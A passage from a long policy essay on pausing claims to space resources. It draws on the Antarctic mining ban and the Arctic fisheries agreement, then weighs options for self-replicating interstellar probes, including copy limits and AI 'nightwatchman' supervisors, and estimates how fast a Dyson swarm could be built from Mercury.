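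The lack of any mines still mattered, because it made changing course easier. If an Australian company had been running a mine in 1989, Hawke would have had to close it, compensate its owners and face its workers. The voluntary pause mattered too, because mining remained on hold when the convention collapsed. If companies had been free to mine until governments agreed on rules, Australia's refusal would have helped the miners.

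### What governments can do after 2048

Many people believe that the Antarctic mining ban expires in 2048. The Australian Antarctic Division calls this a common misconception. The ban has no expiry date, but from 14 January 2048 governments will have another way to amend it. Article 25 sets out the procedure (the text is in the Centre for International Law's *1991 Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty*):

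1. Until then, lifting the ban requires the agreement of every country with a vote. This route stays open afterwards.
2. From 2048, any one voting country can demand a review conference.
3. The conference can adopt an amendment by a majority of the Protocol's parties, as long as the majority includes three-quarters of the 26 countries that had votes in 1991, which means at least 20 of them.
4. An amendment to lift the ban must include a binding system for deciding whether mining is acceptable and on what conditions. It must also protect the position of countries with territorial claims.
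5. The amendment takes effect only after three-quarters of the current voting countries have ratified it, including all 26 from 1991.

The seven claimants are among the 26, so if they voted together they could stop the conference from adopting anything, since only 19 would be left. Even an adopted amendment would need all 26 ratifications. If each country independently had a 90% chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them would do so is

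0.9^26 ≈ 6.5%

In 1991, however, the United States wanted an easier way to leave the Protocol, and the other governments agreed to an exit clause. If an amendment adopted by the conference has not entered into force within three years, any party may give notice and leave two years later. The earliest possible exit by this route is therefore 2053.

A country that wants to mine can't use the clause alone, because 20 of the 26 must first vote for an amendment. But once 20 of them want mining, the other six have much less power to stop it. If their vetoes kept the amendment from taking effect, its supporters could leave and mine anyway. In practice, the clause means that lifting the ban requires a three-quarters majority and a five-year wait rather than unanimity.

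A government that left the Protocol would still be a party to the Antarctic Treaty, so a mine couldn't support a claim to the land. Several other countries might also dispute the mining company's right to be there. Investors who worry about title to lunar ice would have similar worries about Antarctic oil.

For interim restraint, a review date seems better than an expiry date. It guarantees that governments can reopen the question, but the resource stays protected if they fail to agree. The drawback, which Hanson also raised against a long reflection, is that a small minority could keep the ban in place for a very long time. The exit clause is a reasonable remedy in a mining ban, because inspectors could watch a mine for years. It would be dangerous in a ban on interstellar probes, because the first country to leave could launch before the others responded.

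In 2016 the voting countries adopted a resolution noting that the Protocol doesn't expire in 2048, and they promised to keep the mining ban "as a matter of highest priority" (Tracey, *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection*). This is encouraging, but the promise was easy to make when nobody was mining in Antarctica.

### Fish that may not be there

The central Arctic Ocean contains about 2.8 million square kilometres of high seas, an area somewhat larger than the Mediterranean. Canada, Denmark (through Greenland), Norway, Russia and the United States surround it. Year-round ice used to make fishing there impossible, but some of the ice now melts in summer.

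Several of these governments had seen an unregulated fishery collapse. In the 1980s, foreign fleets fished for pollock in a patch of high seas in the middle of the Bering Sea. They caught well over a million tonnes in 1989 and almost nothing by 1992. The countries involved stopped fishing and signed a convention in 1994, which was easier to agree on because there was almost nothing left to catch. The stock has never recovered enough to reopen the fishery.

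The five Arctic coastal countries promised in 2015 to keep their own fishing boats out of the central Arctic Ocean. That promise would have achieved little if other fleets had moved in, so they invited the parties most likely to fish there to negotiate, as ArcticToday's *The International Agreement to Prevent Unregulated Fishing in the High Seas* (2021) describes. IISD (2017) reported that the talks took two years. Ten parties signed in October 2018: the five coastal countries, China, Iceland, Japan, South Korea and the European Union. The agreement required all ten to ratify it and took effect on 25 June 2021.

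The *Agreement to prevent unregulated high seas fisheries in the central Arctic Ocean*, published by Fisheries and Oceans Canada, is a partial ban. Each party promises not to let its vessels fish commercially there except under conservation rules set by a regional fisheries body or by the parties themselves. One such body, the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission, already covers part of the area and could in principle open that part to fishing.

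The parties also run a joint research programme. They meet at least every two years to consider whether the stocks could support a sustainable fishery and whether to start negotiating permanent rules. A party may allow small-scale exploratory fishing under agreed limits, if it tells the others beforehand and shares the results. Under a strict reading, the Moon Agreement bans attempts at mining, which could prevent anyone from finding out whether mining is feasible. Allowing exploratory fishing avoids this problem.

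The agreement's first term lasts 16 years, until June 2037. It then renews automatically for five years at a time unless a party formally objects, either at the last meeting before the term ends or in writing at least six months before it ends. An objection ends the agreement for all ten parties when the term expires. A party can also withdraw at any time on six months' notice, but this frees only that party.

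Silence therefore favours the Arctic agreement, but it would take only one determined opponent to end it. If each party independently had a 95% chance of letting a renewal pass, the agreement would have about a 60% chance of surviving each renewal:

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

The Arctic ban would have only a 36% chance of surviving two renewals. This estimate treats the parties' decisions as independent, but most would object only if fishing looked profitable, and then several might object together. Even so, the Arctic ban would be much easier to end than the Antarctic one. That may have made it easier to sign, since a country that distrusts permanent rules gives up little by accepting a rule it can leave within a year.

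The veil of uncertainty explains only part of the Arctic agreement. Everyone knew which countries had large fishing fleets and the nearest ports. The parties were much less sure whether there would be anything to catch, and the preamble records their belief that commercial fishing was "unlikely to become viable" there in the near future. So the agreement is better evidence that countries will give up a resource of doubtful value than that they will share a valuable one because they can't predict who would get the most from it.

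### Krill and the trouble with low stakes

The krill fishery around Antarctica is a useful comparison because it already makes money and many of the same governments manage it. Fleets catch krill, which are small shrimp-like animals, for fish feed and health supplements. A commission set up under a 1980 convention regulates the catch by consensus.

In late 2026 the krill commission, CCAMLR, failed for the tenth year in a row to create a new marine reserve (Heath 2026, *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica*). It didn't revise its fishing rules either, and pressure to expand the harvest is growing (Heilprin 2026, *Antarctic protection talks fail for 10th year amid krill fishing dispute*). China and Russia have blocked new reserves for a decade. China has also tried to change the conservation rules in ways that resemble Russian proposals (Walters 2026, *China’s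 Antarctic marine protected area has a Soviet name*).

An older krill rule shows how much defaults matter once a resource has value. It spread the permitted catch over several areas so that boats wouldn't take too much from the places where penguins and whales feed. The rule had an expiry date, and it lapsed in 2024 when members couldn't agree to renew it. The next year the fleet concentrated its fishing and reached the overall limit early. The Arctic agreement has a better default because it renews unless a member objects, but a single objection could still make it lapse.

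The comparison with krill is imperfect because Russia's relations with Western governments have also become far worse over the same decade. Countries can still agree to limits when exploitation is already profitable. In 2016 the same commission created a very large reserve in the Ross Sea, where boats were already catching toothfish, and China and Russia accepted it. But members had negotiated for years, left some areas open to fishing, and limited the main reserve to 35 years.

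Low stakes also have drawbacks. Governments pay little attention to a resource nobody can use, so they may leave it out of a treaty, as they did with Antarctic minerals in 1959, or write terms too vague to settle a later dispute. A government that agrees to a rule because it seems irrelevant may also change its mind when the rule starts to matter, and the seabed regime is now under that kind of pressure.

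Antarctic mining would probably still lose money if it were legal, so even a weak ban would have lasted until now. Thirty-five years without a mine is therefore little evidence that the ban would hold against a company that could make billions of dollars by mining there.

*The Study of International Regimes* (Levy, Young and Zurn, 1995) offers a better test of whether a regime works. Clear violations must be rare, countries harmed by a violation must protest by citing the rules, and the violator must not deny that the rules apply. The paper calls written rules that countries disregard a "dead letter" regime.

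Russia's surveys in Antarctic waters are a small trial of the mining ban. In 2024 a British parliamentary committee heard that a Russian survey ship had found signs of oil and gas equivalent to about 511 billion barrels of oil, nearly twice Saudi Arabia's proven reserves. The figure is very speculative because nobody has drilled there. Critics said Russia was prospecting in breach of the Protocol, while Russia said the surveys were scientific. By the test of Levy and colleagues this is fairly good news, because Russia defended itself under the rules rather than rejecting them. The surveys also show how a country can prepare to exploit a resource while staying within the exception for research.

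### Why these bans have outlasted others

From the start, the Antarctic and Arctic bans included the countries whose participation mattered most. Both superpowers helped write the Antarctic Treaty, and the Arctic agreement couldn't take effect until the countries with the most relevant fleets had joined. The Moon Agreement, by contrast, took effect after five countries had ratified it, none of which could reach the Moon. A pause on space claims should probably work like the Arctic agreement and begin only when every country that can launch large payloads has joined. Each of those countries could then block the pause from starting, but a pause that left one of them out would achieve little.

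Members also had to give up little that they already had. The claimants in Antarctica kept their claims, while the United States and the Soviet Union kept their right not to recognise them. The Arctic parties didn't have to decide who would get the fish. The Moon Agreement and the original seabed rules required much more of rich countries, which had to promise to share the proceeds. This supports having a first agreement that only prevents claims and a later one that divides the resources. However, if the odds in the racing example move from 50–50 to 90–10 during the pause, the laggard will wish it had settled its share at the beginning.

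Both bans are easy to understand, and large violations are hard to hide. An Antarctic mine would need a port, fuel and hundreds of workers, and a fishing fleet is visible from the air. Inspectors only need to check whether a mine exists, rather than judge whether it benefits all humanity. Similar rules could cover large mines on the Moon, but a small probe built inside an ordinary spacecraft factory would be much harder to spot.

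Members also had worthwhile research to do in both places while they waited. Research costs far less than mining or industrial fishing and benefits from cooperation. Thousands of scientists have built careers on access to Antarctica, and governments value the prestige of their stations, so an organised group now stands to lose something if the system breaks down. Astronomers and planetary scientists are the beginnings of such a group for space.

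The long time available for negotiation may be the hardest advantage to reproduce in space. The mining ban took effect 28 years after companies first asked about Antarctic minerals, and Antarctica was too cold and remote to mine throughout that period. If AI made space industry profitable within a few years, governments would have to agree on similar rules much faster, and at least one of them might already be too far ahead to need a deal.

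## A moratorium on self-replicating probes

Nobody can yet build a self-replicating probe, so a government that promised not to launch one would give up about as little as governments did when they banned Antarctic mining in 1991. But a violation would be far more serious. Other governments could shut an illegal Antarctic mine years after it opened, and most of the continent would still be untouched. One illegal probe could settle star after star without further help from its owner, and within a few years it might be impossible to catch.

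### How a machine could copy itself

In the late 1940s von Neumann worked on a puzzle about self-copying machines. Such a machine needs a description of itself. But the description is part of the machine, so it seems to need a description of the description, and so on forever. His solution was to use one set of instructions in two ways. The Canadian space engineer Alex Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, lists the parts:

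- a factory that turns raw material into components and assembles them
- a copier that duplicates instructions
- a controller that runs the factory and the copier
- the instructions, which describe everything except themselves

The controller follows the instructions to build a new factory, copier and controller. The copier then duplicates the instructions without interpreting them. The new machine is complete once it receives the duplicate. Living cells use DNA in the same two ways, reading it to make proteins and copying it when they divide.

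In 1980 a NASA summer study examined a factory that would copy itself from lunar soil. *Replicating Systems Concepts* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) cites rising energy costs and the gradual depletion of good ores on Earth as reasons to want one. The study's participants thought such a factory could make at least nine-tenths of its own parts and import the rest, such as microchips.

Robert Freitas also applied the idea to interstellar travel that year, in *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (1980). *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes the paper as the first quantitative engineering analysis of a complete self-replicating interstellar probe. Freitas assumed technology about ten times better than that of the time. He enlarged Daedalus, a British design for a fusion-powered starship that would have flown past its target, so that it could brake. The probe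 would carry a robotic factory of about 450 tonnes. Centauri Dreams' *Probing the Galaxy* (2022) describes the 13 kinds of robot aboard, including miners, metallurgists and assemblers, as well as balloons that would collect fuel from a giant planet's atmosphere.

In Valdes and Freitas's *Comparison of Reproducing and Nonreproducing Starprobe Strategies for Galactic Exploration*, the probe would land on one of that planet's moons and spend 500 years building a full-sized factory. The factory would then produce one new probe every 500 years, so the first copy would leave about a thousand years after the original landed.

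### What engineers can and can't yet copy

Engineers call the copying loop closed when a machine can supply everything its copy needs. Ellery says a self-replicating probe needs this closure in matter, energy and information.

His group has made the most progress on matter. It has compiled a short list of materials that asteroids could supply, including iron, nickel, aluminium, glass and silicone plastic. It has 3D-printed a working electric motor, although people still had to do some of the assembly. It has also deposited molten aluminium directly onto silicone plastic, a step towards printing wires and insulation together, and used an earlier printed motor to make two jointed panels assemble themselves.

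Electronics are the biggest gap. Microchips require extremely clean factories and thousands of specialised suppliers, and no probe could carry all of that. Ellery proposes vacuum tubes instead because they need only a few materials, but by 2022 his group had not printed one.

Simple electronics make it harder to store the instructions. For memory, Ellery suggests tiny magnetic rings like those in computers of the 1960s, which resist radiation well. By his figures, such memory held about a million bits per cubic metre. One gigabyte would therefore take up

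8 × 10^9 bits ÷ 10^6 bits per m³ = 8,000 m³

or about three Olympic swimming pools. A read-only version would be more compact, and modern manufacturing might shrink both, but Ellery calls that conjectural.

To close the energy loop, a machine must generate more energy than it takes to mine the rock, refine it and build the next machine, including the next power plant. Nobody has shown this with equipment made entirely from local rock.

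Engineers can make some components of a self-replicating machine in a laboratory, but nobody has achieved full self-replication, even with a simple robot on Earth. Calling the technology "imminent" therefore looks premature. The description could still prove right if AI takes over most of the research, since the remaining problems are in manufacturing and don't seem to require new physics.

Partial closure would be very useful near Earth. A lunar factory that made 95% of its own mass would turn each tonne of imported parts into 20 tonnes of machinery. An interstellar probe has no supply line, so it needs full closure or a stock of whatever it can't make. If it carried a tonne of chips and each copy needed 10 kg, it could make only 100 copies. A moratorium could therefore take effect when an automated factory first makes all its own control electronics. Lunar industry could grow for years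 before reaching that point.

### Tipler's empty galaxy and the reply

The argument for restraint grew out of a dispute about whether intelligent aliens exist. Around 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler argued that any advanced species would build self-replicating probes, because a few launches would be enough to explore everything. Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe* quotes his claim that such a machine, combined with the rockets of the day, could cover the Galaxy in less than 300 million years. The Galaxy is more than ten billion years old and nobody has found a probe here, so Tipler concluded that it has no other intelligent species.

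Ellery estimates that if each probe makes two copies and keeps working, the population triples with every generation, and 24 generations produce about 424 billion probes, roughly two for every star in the Galaxy. At a tenth of the speed of light, they would need about a million years to cross the Galaxy.

The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that a prudent civilisation would not build such machines. They worried mainly about unchecked doubling. Starting from one 450-tonne machine, about 118 doublings would produce machines weighing as much as all the stars in the Milky Way. This couldn't happen, because most of that matter is hydrogen and helium inside stars, and Ellery points out that replicators in general can spread only as far as resources allow. But a population that stopped only when it ran out of asteroids would still be a disaster for anyone who wanted to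 use the asteroids.

Ellery answers that self-replicating probes are too useful for everyone to give up. They could scout ahead of settlers, insure against a disaster at home and secure a first-mover advantage. Every civilisation would have to refrain, because a single exception would be enough to fill the Galaxy with them.

The possibility of a single exception is a good objection to Sagan and Newman's explanation for the absence of aliens, which depends on every species in the Galaxy refraining from launching self-replicating probes. It is also a problem for a moratorium, which a single launch could defeat. However, people can hope to prevent exceptions on one planet without assuming that every other species would do the same. They can learn little from the empty sky about whether restraint works, since astronomers would see the same thing if it always worked or if nobody else had ever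 existed.

### Racing and the cosmic commons

Hanson, who later attacked the long reflection, gave a different reason to worry in his 1998 paper *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, one that does not depend on machines malfunctioning. In his model, settlers may keep whatever they reach first. At each new star, some stay and use its resources to live well, while others spend nearly everything on sending out more and faster probes. The second group reaches the next stars first, so its descendants make up a growing share of the frontier. Eventually the leading wave consists almost entirely of settlers who use up what they find to keep moving, even if the people who launched the original probes did not want this.

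A race to claim stars can waste a lot of energy on small gains in speed. Accelerating a kilogram to 99.9% of light speed takes about 3.5 times as much energy as accelerating it to 99%. On a journey of 1,000 light years, the faster probe arrives after about 1,001 years and the slower one after 1,010. Arriving nine years earlier lets the faster probe's owner claim the star first, but humanity as a whole gains almost nothing from it.

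Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* repeats Hanson's concern but says the size of the waste is unclear, because nobody knows how quickly settlers could harvest most of a star's energy and put it into probes. Hanson's model supports deciding ownership in advance, as Peterson and colleagues propose, at least as strongly as it supports waiting. The difficulty is getting distant settlers to respect the agreed division.

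In the more recent *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Jordan Stone argues that some disasters could spread through a whole galaxy, so each additional independent settlement is another place where one could start. If a million settlements each had a one-in-a-million chance per century of starting such a disaster, the chance of at least one in a century would be about 63%. The argument depends on whether such disasters are physically possible, which nobody knows.

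### Why a rule has to work before launch

Suppose a probe leaves illegally at speed *v*₁ and a faster craft sets off after it *T* years later at speed *v*₂. With speeds as fractions of the speed of light, the pursuer catches up at a distance, in light years, of

*v*₁ × *v*₂ × *T* ÷ (*v*₂ − *v*₁)

The table shows the result for a ten-year head start.

| Probe's speed | Pursuer's speed | Distance when caught |
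|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 light years |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 99 light years |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | about 1,100 light years |
| 0.99 | 1 (a beam of light) | 990 light years |

A pursuer could catch the slow probe before it was halfway to the nearest star. A probe at 0.9 of light speed could reach any of the roughly 16,000 stars within 99 light years of the Sun before a pursuer caught it. At 0.99 of light speed, not even a laser beam could catch the probe in time, so no future engine could make a pursuer fast enough.

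A pursuer fast enough to catch a probe must still stop it, either by finding and hitting a small, dark object or by braking at the destination and fighting whatever is already there.

How long a probe takes to copy itself also matters. If Freitas's probe went to a star 10 light years away, pursuers could arrive nine years after it and find it centuries from finishing its factory. Ellery expects copying to take a few years at most, so nine years might be enough for several copies to leave in different directions, each needing its own pursuer. An owner in a hurry could instead send thousands of probes to different stars at the start.

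Punishing the owner afterwards would not bring the probes back. Cooper (2014) argues in *The Interstellar Ethics of Self-Replicating Probes* that people must take responsibility for what their probes do, but there is little law on this. Governments register the objects they launch from Earth, but no treaty specifies who is responsible for a probe built several generations later at another star.

### A ban on leaving, with or without an exemption for science

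A flat ban on launches beyond the solar system would be the easiest rule to check. Inspectors would need to know only a craft's speed and direction, not its purpose. Anything that starts near Earth's distance from the Sun and moves faster than about 42 km/s relative to the Sun will leave the solar system unless something slows it down. The ban would also rule out some scientific missions, such as successors to the Voyagers.

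The ban would be much harder to monitor once industry had spread through the solar system. Someone might be able to hide a launch from an automated factory on a distant asteroid, which would be impossible with a launch from Florida. The ban also wouldn't stop anyone from building self-replicating machines inside the solar system, and someone with enough of them could prepare a very large launch in secret. A ban on leaving the solar system therefore needs some monitoring of industry in space.

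In his Forethought essay, MacAskill suggested an exemption for trips with a scientific purpose. Purpose is a poor test for self-replicating probes, because Freitas, Tipler and Ellery all recommended them for exploration, and a probe that can map a planet can also occupy it for its owner.

A test based on equipment would work better than one based on intentions, because an inspector could check for brakes more easily than for bad intentions. Negotiators could limit the exemption to craft that can't stop at their destination. Breakthrough Starshot, a project announced in 2016, proposed craft of this kind, which would weigh a few grams and fly past a nearby star at a fifth of the speed of light. They would have no brakes and no factory, so they couldn't take anything. The limit would still allow photographs of other planets, but it would exclude orbiters and landers, and scientists would probably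 object strongly to that.

### A limit on copying

In *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, Ellery (2022) proposes letting probes copy themselves for only a limited number of generations. Human cells have a similar limit. Each division shortens the protective ends of the chromosomes, and the cell stops dividing after about 50 divisions.

Ellery's machine would have a tail of blank memory cells. Before making a copy, it would physically remove one cell from its own tail, then build the copy with a tail of the same reduced length. Copying would stop when the tail ran out. If each machine made two copies per generation, 13 generations would produce about 1.6 million machines (3^13). Freitas and Merkle had already listed the basic idea, an internal counter that would end a machine's ability to replicate.

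Ellery acknowledges that the limit could fail. A machine that makes two copies per generation needs a second counter to stop it at two. If that counter sticks, the machine can keep copying, which he compares to cancer. As a backup, he would store a computer virus that activates when a machine starts a third copy. The virus would rewrite the machine's neural networks so that they could only output their own settings. He rejects the simpler option of cutting the connections because tiny metal whiskers sometimes grow in electronics and could reconnect them. In an editorial, *The prospect of von Neumann probes* (2022), he adds that runaway copying calls for several layers of protection that nobody has yet explored.

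The limit on copying would have to be extremely reliable. Suppose each of Ellery's 424 billion probes had an independent one-in-a-billion chance of losing its limit. About 424 of them would then be free to copy themselves without end, and even one could start runaway replication. To keep the chance of any failure below 5%, the failure rate per probe could be no more than about one in eight trillion.

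A limit on generations also works badly over interstellar distances. Ellery assumes that early journeys would be about 10 light years long. Twenty-four such journeys reach at most 240 light years, a region with about 230,000 stars, far too few for the 424 billion probes. Reaching the far side of the Galaxy in steps of 10 light years would take thousands of generations, and a counter set that high would hardly limit numbers. The limit works much better for machines on the Moon, where distance doesn't matter.

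Other safeguards also work mainly near home. In *To evolve or not to evolve*, Ellery and Eiben (2019) propose making lunar machines depend on scarce materials whose supply people could cut off. Ellery later says that, of the safeguards in that paper, only error-correcting codes would suit an interstellar probe. These codes add redundant information to the instructions, which lets a machine detect and repair mistakes before passing them on. This stops the machines from evolving, but it also preserves any bad instructions the owner gave them.

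A reader of Centauri Dreams suggested that a probe should copy itself only after receiving a signal from the people who sent it. The default is attractive because silence would stop the copying. The senders could transmit permission years ahead so that it arrived on time. But whoever held the authorization code could decide who expanded, and a rival who stole it could restart the machines.

An owner can choose to leave these safeguards out. A limit on copying protects against accidents, but interim restraint mostly concerns deliberate claims. A fleet that stopped copying after 13 generations, as its owner intended, could still occupy more than a million star systems.

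### A supervisor aboard every probe

Forethought's proposal is aimed at deliberate misuse. A superintelligent "nightwatchman" would travel with each probe and enforce a short code wherever the probe settled. The code would protect property, forbid anything that could destroy the universe, and forbid suffering on an enormous scale. Its steps are roughly these:

1. Nobody may send a probe out of the solar system without a nightwatchman. Launches might have to wait until people have thought carefully about its design and rules, and perhaps until technology is nearly mature.
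2. The nightwatchman keeps a decisive strategic advantage within the new colony. It monitors large industry and any new superintelligence that could threaten its control.
3. It stops further probes from leaving unless they carry a copy of it and obey any rules against wasteful racing.
4. It prevents forbidden activities, which probably means that it must be able to audit how the colony uses its computers and other resources.
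5. It accepts new rules from a legitimate authority, for example after a vote, for as long as messages can still reach it.

It could also enforce contracts between distant settlements and perhaps collect taxes. Suppose someone on Earth promises to run a project for someone in the Andromeda galaxy in return for a similar favour. If the partner cheats, the news takes about two million years to arrive. A nightwatchman at each end could check that both kept their word. (This is separate from the peacekeeping AI for Earth in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*.)

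The requirement wouldn't need to cover very slow probes or probes that can't replicate, which Forethought says pose no threat. The supervisor has to be in place by the time anyone launches a probe that could win a race for space or set off a galaxy-wide disaster. Nobody knows where that threshold lies. The pursuit table suggests a rough answer for speed, since a probe at a tenth of light speed is easy to overtake if faster craft are ready, while one at nine-tenths is not. Forethought warns against sending probes first and supervisors later, because the probes might outrun or overpower the supervisors.

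#### Drawbacks Forethought admits

Adopting the proposal would itself be a lock-in event. A code that is too broad or too hard to change could block moral progress, and one that is too narrow or too easy to change would leave openings for abuse. Forethought wants careful reflection before anyone finalizes the code, so a moratorium would have to come first.

Identical nightwatchmen could also share a flaw. Using many designs would avoid this but increase the chance that at least one is faulty. If each design had a 1% chance of a serious flaw, a single design would leave a 1% chance that everything failed together. With 100 independent designs, the chance that at least one failed would be

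1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

although each failure would affect only part of space. Which is better depends on the danger. Many designs would be sensible against local tyranny, since most places would be spared. They would be a terrible choice against vacuum decay, a hypothetical disaster in which space itself collapses into a more stable state and the collapse spreads at the speed of light.

Forethought accepts that surveillance would have to be fairly extensive and that some people's ideas of freedom or privacy rule it out. To address this, the supervisors could switch themselves off once settlers have reached every available star and the expansion of space has separated the galaxies, though nobody would then prevent suffering. Forethought would probably oppose its own proposal if engineers couldn't strongly guarantee that the AI would enforce only the narrow code.

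That guarantee looks very demanding. Forethought wants the expected number of failures across all settlements to be well below one. With 200 billion stars in the Milky Way, each supervisor would need a lifetime failure rate far below one in 200 billion. Backups can protect against random faults at this level, but not against a designer's misunderstanding.

The rule could also make lawful probes slower to develop and slower to copy themselves than unlawful ones, a practical problem that Forethought doesn't discuss. A lawful probe would have to build the hardware for a superintelligence at every stop, while an unlawful one might need only vacuum tubes. In Ellery's magnetic memory, a terabyte would take up 8 million cubic metres, about three times the volume of the Great Pyramid. The rule would work only if somebody stopped unlawful probes from leaving the solar system.

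In a comment on a Forethought cross-post, one reader preferred to learn by trial and error before anyone left the solar system. People would receive ten times more resources at each step and examine what went wrong before the next. About seven more steps would give each person an equal share of a Dyson swarm. This is also a sensible way to test a supervisor, because people could still repair or replace one that failed near Earth.

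### What waiting would cost

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known estimate of the potential lives lost by delaying space colonization in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He assumed that the local supercluster of galaxies contains about 10^13 stars and that each could support 10^10 people. On these assumptions, every second of delay loses the potential for about 10^14 human lives.

Despite this seemingly overwhelming reason to launch at once, Bostrom concluded that safety matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny fraction of the potential value, whereas a permanent catastrophe could lose all of it. He wrote that, from a utilitarian point of view, reducing the risk of such a catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

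Ord's estimate of the loss from cosmic expansion leads to a similar answer. One part in five billion each year is about four of the 20 billion galaxies within reach. Counting only this loss, a pause of a century is worthwhile if it improves the expected value of the future by more than

100 ÷ 5,000,000,000 = 1 in 50 million

The moratorium also need not be a large sacrifice for people who care mainly about those alive today. Hardly anyone now living would benefit from a star 1,000 light years away, and the solar system has more energy than they could use.

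The risk of extinction is a more serious objection to a moratorium than the loss of galaxies. While humanity stays around one star, a single disaster could end it. Ord puts the risk of extinction from natural causes at about 1 in 10,000 per century. Over a thousand years that is roughly 0.1%, which is 5,000 times the share of galaxies lost in the same period. Risks from human technology are probably far higher. Settlements elsewhere in the solar system would protect against many natural disasters, and a ban on interstellar probes would allow them. They would protect less against a hostile superintelligence, but such an AI could probably follow people to other stars as well. The risk of extinction is therefore a good reason to keep the pause short and let people settle other planets, but a weak reason to launch probes immediately.

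All these estimates assume that everyone waits. A country that waited alone could lose almost everything, because a rival that launched a year earlier at the same speed would reach every star first. A treaty could release the other parties from their promise as soon as someone broke it, but by then they would be competing for whatever the first launch had missed.

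## Limits on dismantling planets and capturing the Sun's energy

A ban on interstellar probes would still let one country collect most of the Sun's energy with a Dyson swarm. The swarm could later power a very large launch of probes, and long before it was complete it might let its builder dominate everyone else on Earth. Governments could limit how much mass anyone moves, how much power anyone captures, or how fast anyone's space industry grows. To choose between these limits, they would need to know how a swarm is likely to grow.

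### Taking Mercury apart

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) calculates how quickly robots could build a swarm of solar collectors from the planet Mercury. The title refers to the six hours in which the Sun's total output would supply enough energy to send probes to every reachable galaxy. Mercury is a suitable source of material because it is close to the Sun and about 70% metal.

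Pulling a planet apart against its own gravity takes a lot of energy, but the Sun gives off that much very quickly. Armstrong and Sandberg put Mercury's binding energy, the energy needed to separate all its material, at 1.80 × 10^30 joules:

1.80 × 10^30 J ÷ 3.8 × 10^26 W ≈ 4,700 seconds ≈ 79 minutes

Nobody starts with the Sun's whole output, however, so the builders have to work up to it through a feedback loop:

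1. Robots cover one square kilometre of Mercury with solar panels.
2. A tenth of the usable energy throws material into space, for example with electromagnetic launchers. The rest goes into breaking up and reprocessing rock, or is lost.
3. Half of the material is suitable for making collectors.
4. Robots take five years to turn it into collectors and put them in the right orbit.
5. The new collectors beam energy back to Mercury, and the robots use it to launch more material. After losses, a third of the sunlight they catch is usable.

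In full sunlight, the first square kilometre of collectors would receive about 9.2 billion watts. A third of that is usable, and a tenth of the usable power goes to lifting material, which leaves about 0.3 billion watts. Lifting a kilogram takes about nine million joules, so the robots could launch about 34 kg a second. Half of that mass becomes new collectors weighing about 4 kg per square metre, so the first square kilometre could lift enough material for another in less than three days.

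Processing takes five years, so the builders would get no return until year five. By year ten they would have about 680 square kilometres of collectors, and by year fifteen about 235,000. After that, growth becomes more continuous, and power doubles roughly every eight months. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that Mercury would be gone after 31 years and 85 days.

Most of the material leaves in the last four years because the launch rate doubles six times in that period. This is a 64-fold increase, so only about a sixty-fourth of the planet leaves before then. More than 98% of Mercury would remain after 27 years.

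### How far to trust the 31 years

The growth of power depends much more on processing time than on the energy needed to lift material. Armstrong and Sandberg think the details hardly matter as long as the loop works, which is mostly right about energy. If lifting material took ten times as much energy as they assume, power would still double about once a year. But if the robots needed six months instead of five years to process material, power would double in less than six weeks.

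The model includes energy for reprocessing rock but no time or material for building the mines, launchers and factories, which would also have to double every eight months.

Heat is a worse problem. The blogger thequantummilkman points out in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* that most of the energy sent to Mercury would warm it. If the Sun's whole output went there as heat, the surface would have to reach about 97,000 K to radiate it away. Even the few thousandths of the Sun's output that the Mercury model sends near the end would heat the surface to around 20,000 K. No known material stays solid much above 4,000 K, and Mercury's rock and iron melt at around 2,000 K.

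A planet can radiate only so much heat at a given temperature, which limits how fast anyone can take it apart. If half of the energy lifts material and half becomes heat, dismantling Mercury would take about 53 years at 4,000 K and about 850 years at 2,000 K. This assumption is more generous than Armstrong and Sandberg's, which is that one-tenth of the energy lifts material.

However, builders would not need the whole planet. Armstrong and Sandberg's figure of 4 kg per square metre comes from spreading half of Mercury over a complete sphere, but they expect the collectors to be mostly film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, held up by struts. Using only 1% of Mercury would take about 1.7% of the energy needed to dismantle all of it, cutting the 850 years to about 14. Builders could also mine asteroids, which shed heat more easily because they are small and spread out. The asteroid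 belt has less than 1% of Mercury's mass, but half of the belt would be enough to surround the Sun with an iron film more than three thousandths of a millimetre thick.

The 31-year figure is probably too short for dismantling Mercury and may be too long for building a swarm. A ban on dismantling planets would protect Mercury without preventing a swarm.

### Stone's three stages

Jordan Stone argues in *3 Stages of Competition for the Long-Term Future* that one actor could take control of the future at any of three stages. The first is on Earth, through AI or self-replicating machines. If nobody wins there, the second is in the solar system, through a Dyson swarm. The third is the race to other stars. Stone thinks the first stage determines about 70% of the long-term future, the second about 30%, and the third almost none. An actor who wanted to control other star systems would do better to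 capture the Sun's energy first, because they could use it to launch faster probes and stop those of rivals.

Stone expects that construction could start between 2035 and 2060 and take 20 to 60 years. That duration comes mostly from an unpublished model, in which Stone reworked Armstrong and Sandberg's calculation to include asteroids, closer orbits and refining costs. Stone hasn't shared the model, partly because it is unfinished and partly from concern about showing people that swarms are easier to build than they thought. Nobody else can therefore check the 20-to-60-year range, which Stone describes as a subjective opinion.

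Stone's figures for the value of a head start are easier to test. The first builder's collectors would cover about 80 times their original area four years after the loop starts, and about 150 times after five years. Both figures imply a doubling time of about eight months, the same as in the Mercury calculation. If the first builder had spent $500 million, a rival who noticed after four years would have to spend $40 billion to catch up.

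Forty billion dollars is less than a twentieth of what the United States spends on defence each year, so a large government could still catch up at that point if it could build and launch the hardware in time. After eight years at the same rate, catching up would cost over $3 trillion.

What a lead is worth depends heavily on the doubling time. If two builders grow at the same rate, the leader stays ahead by a factor of

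2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

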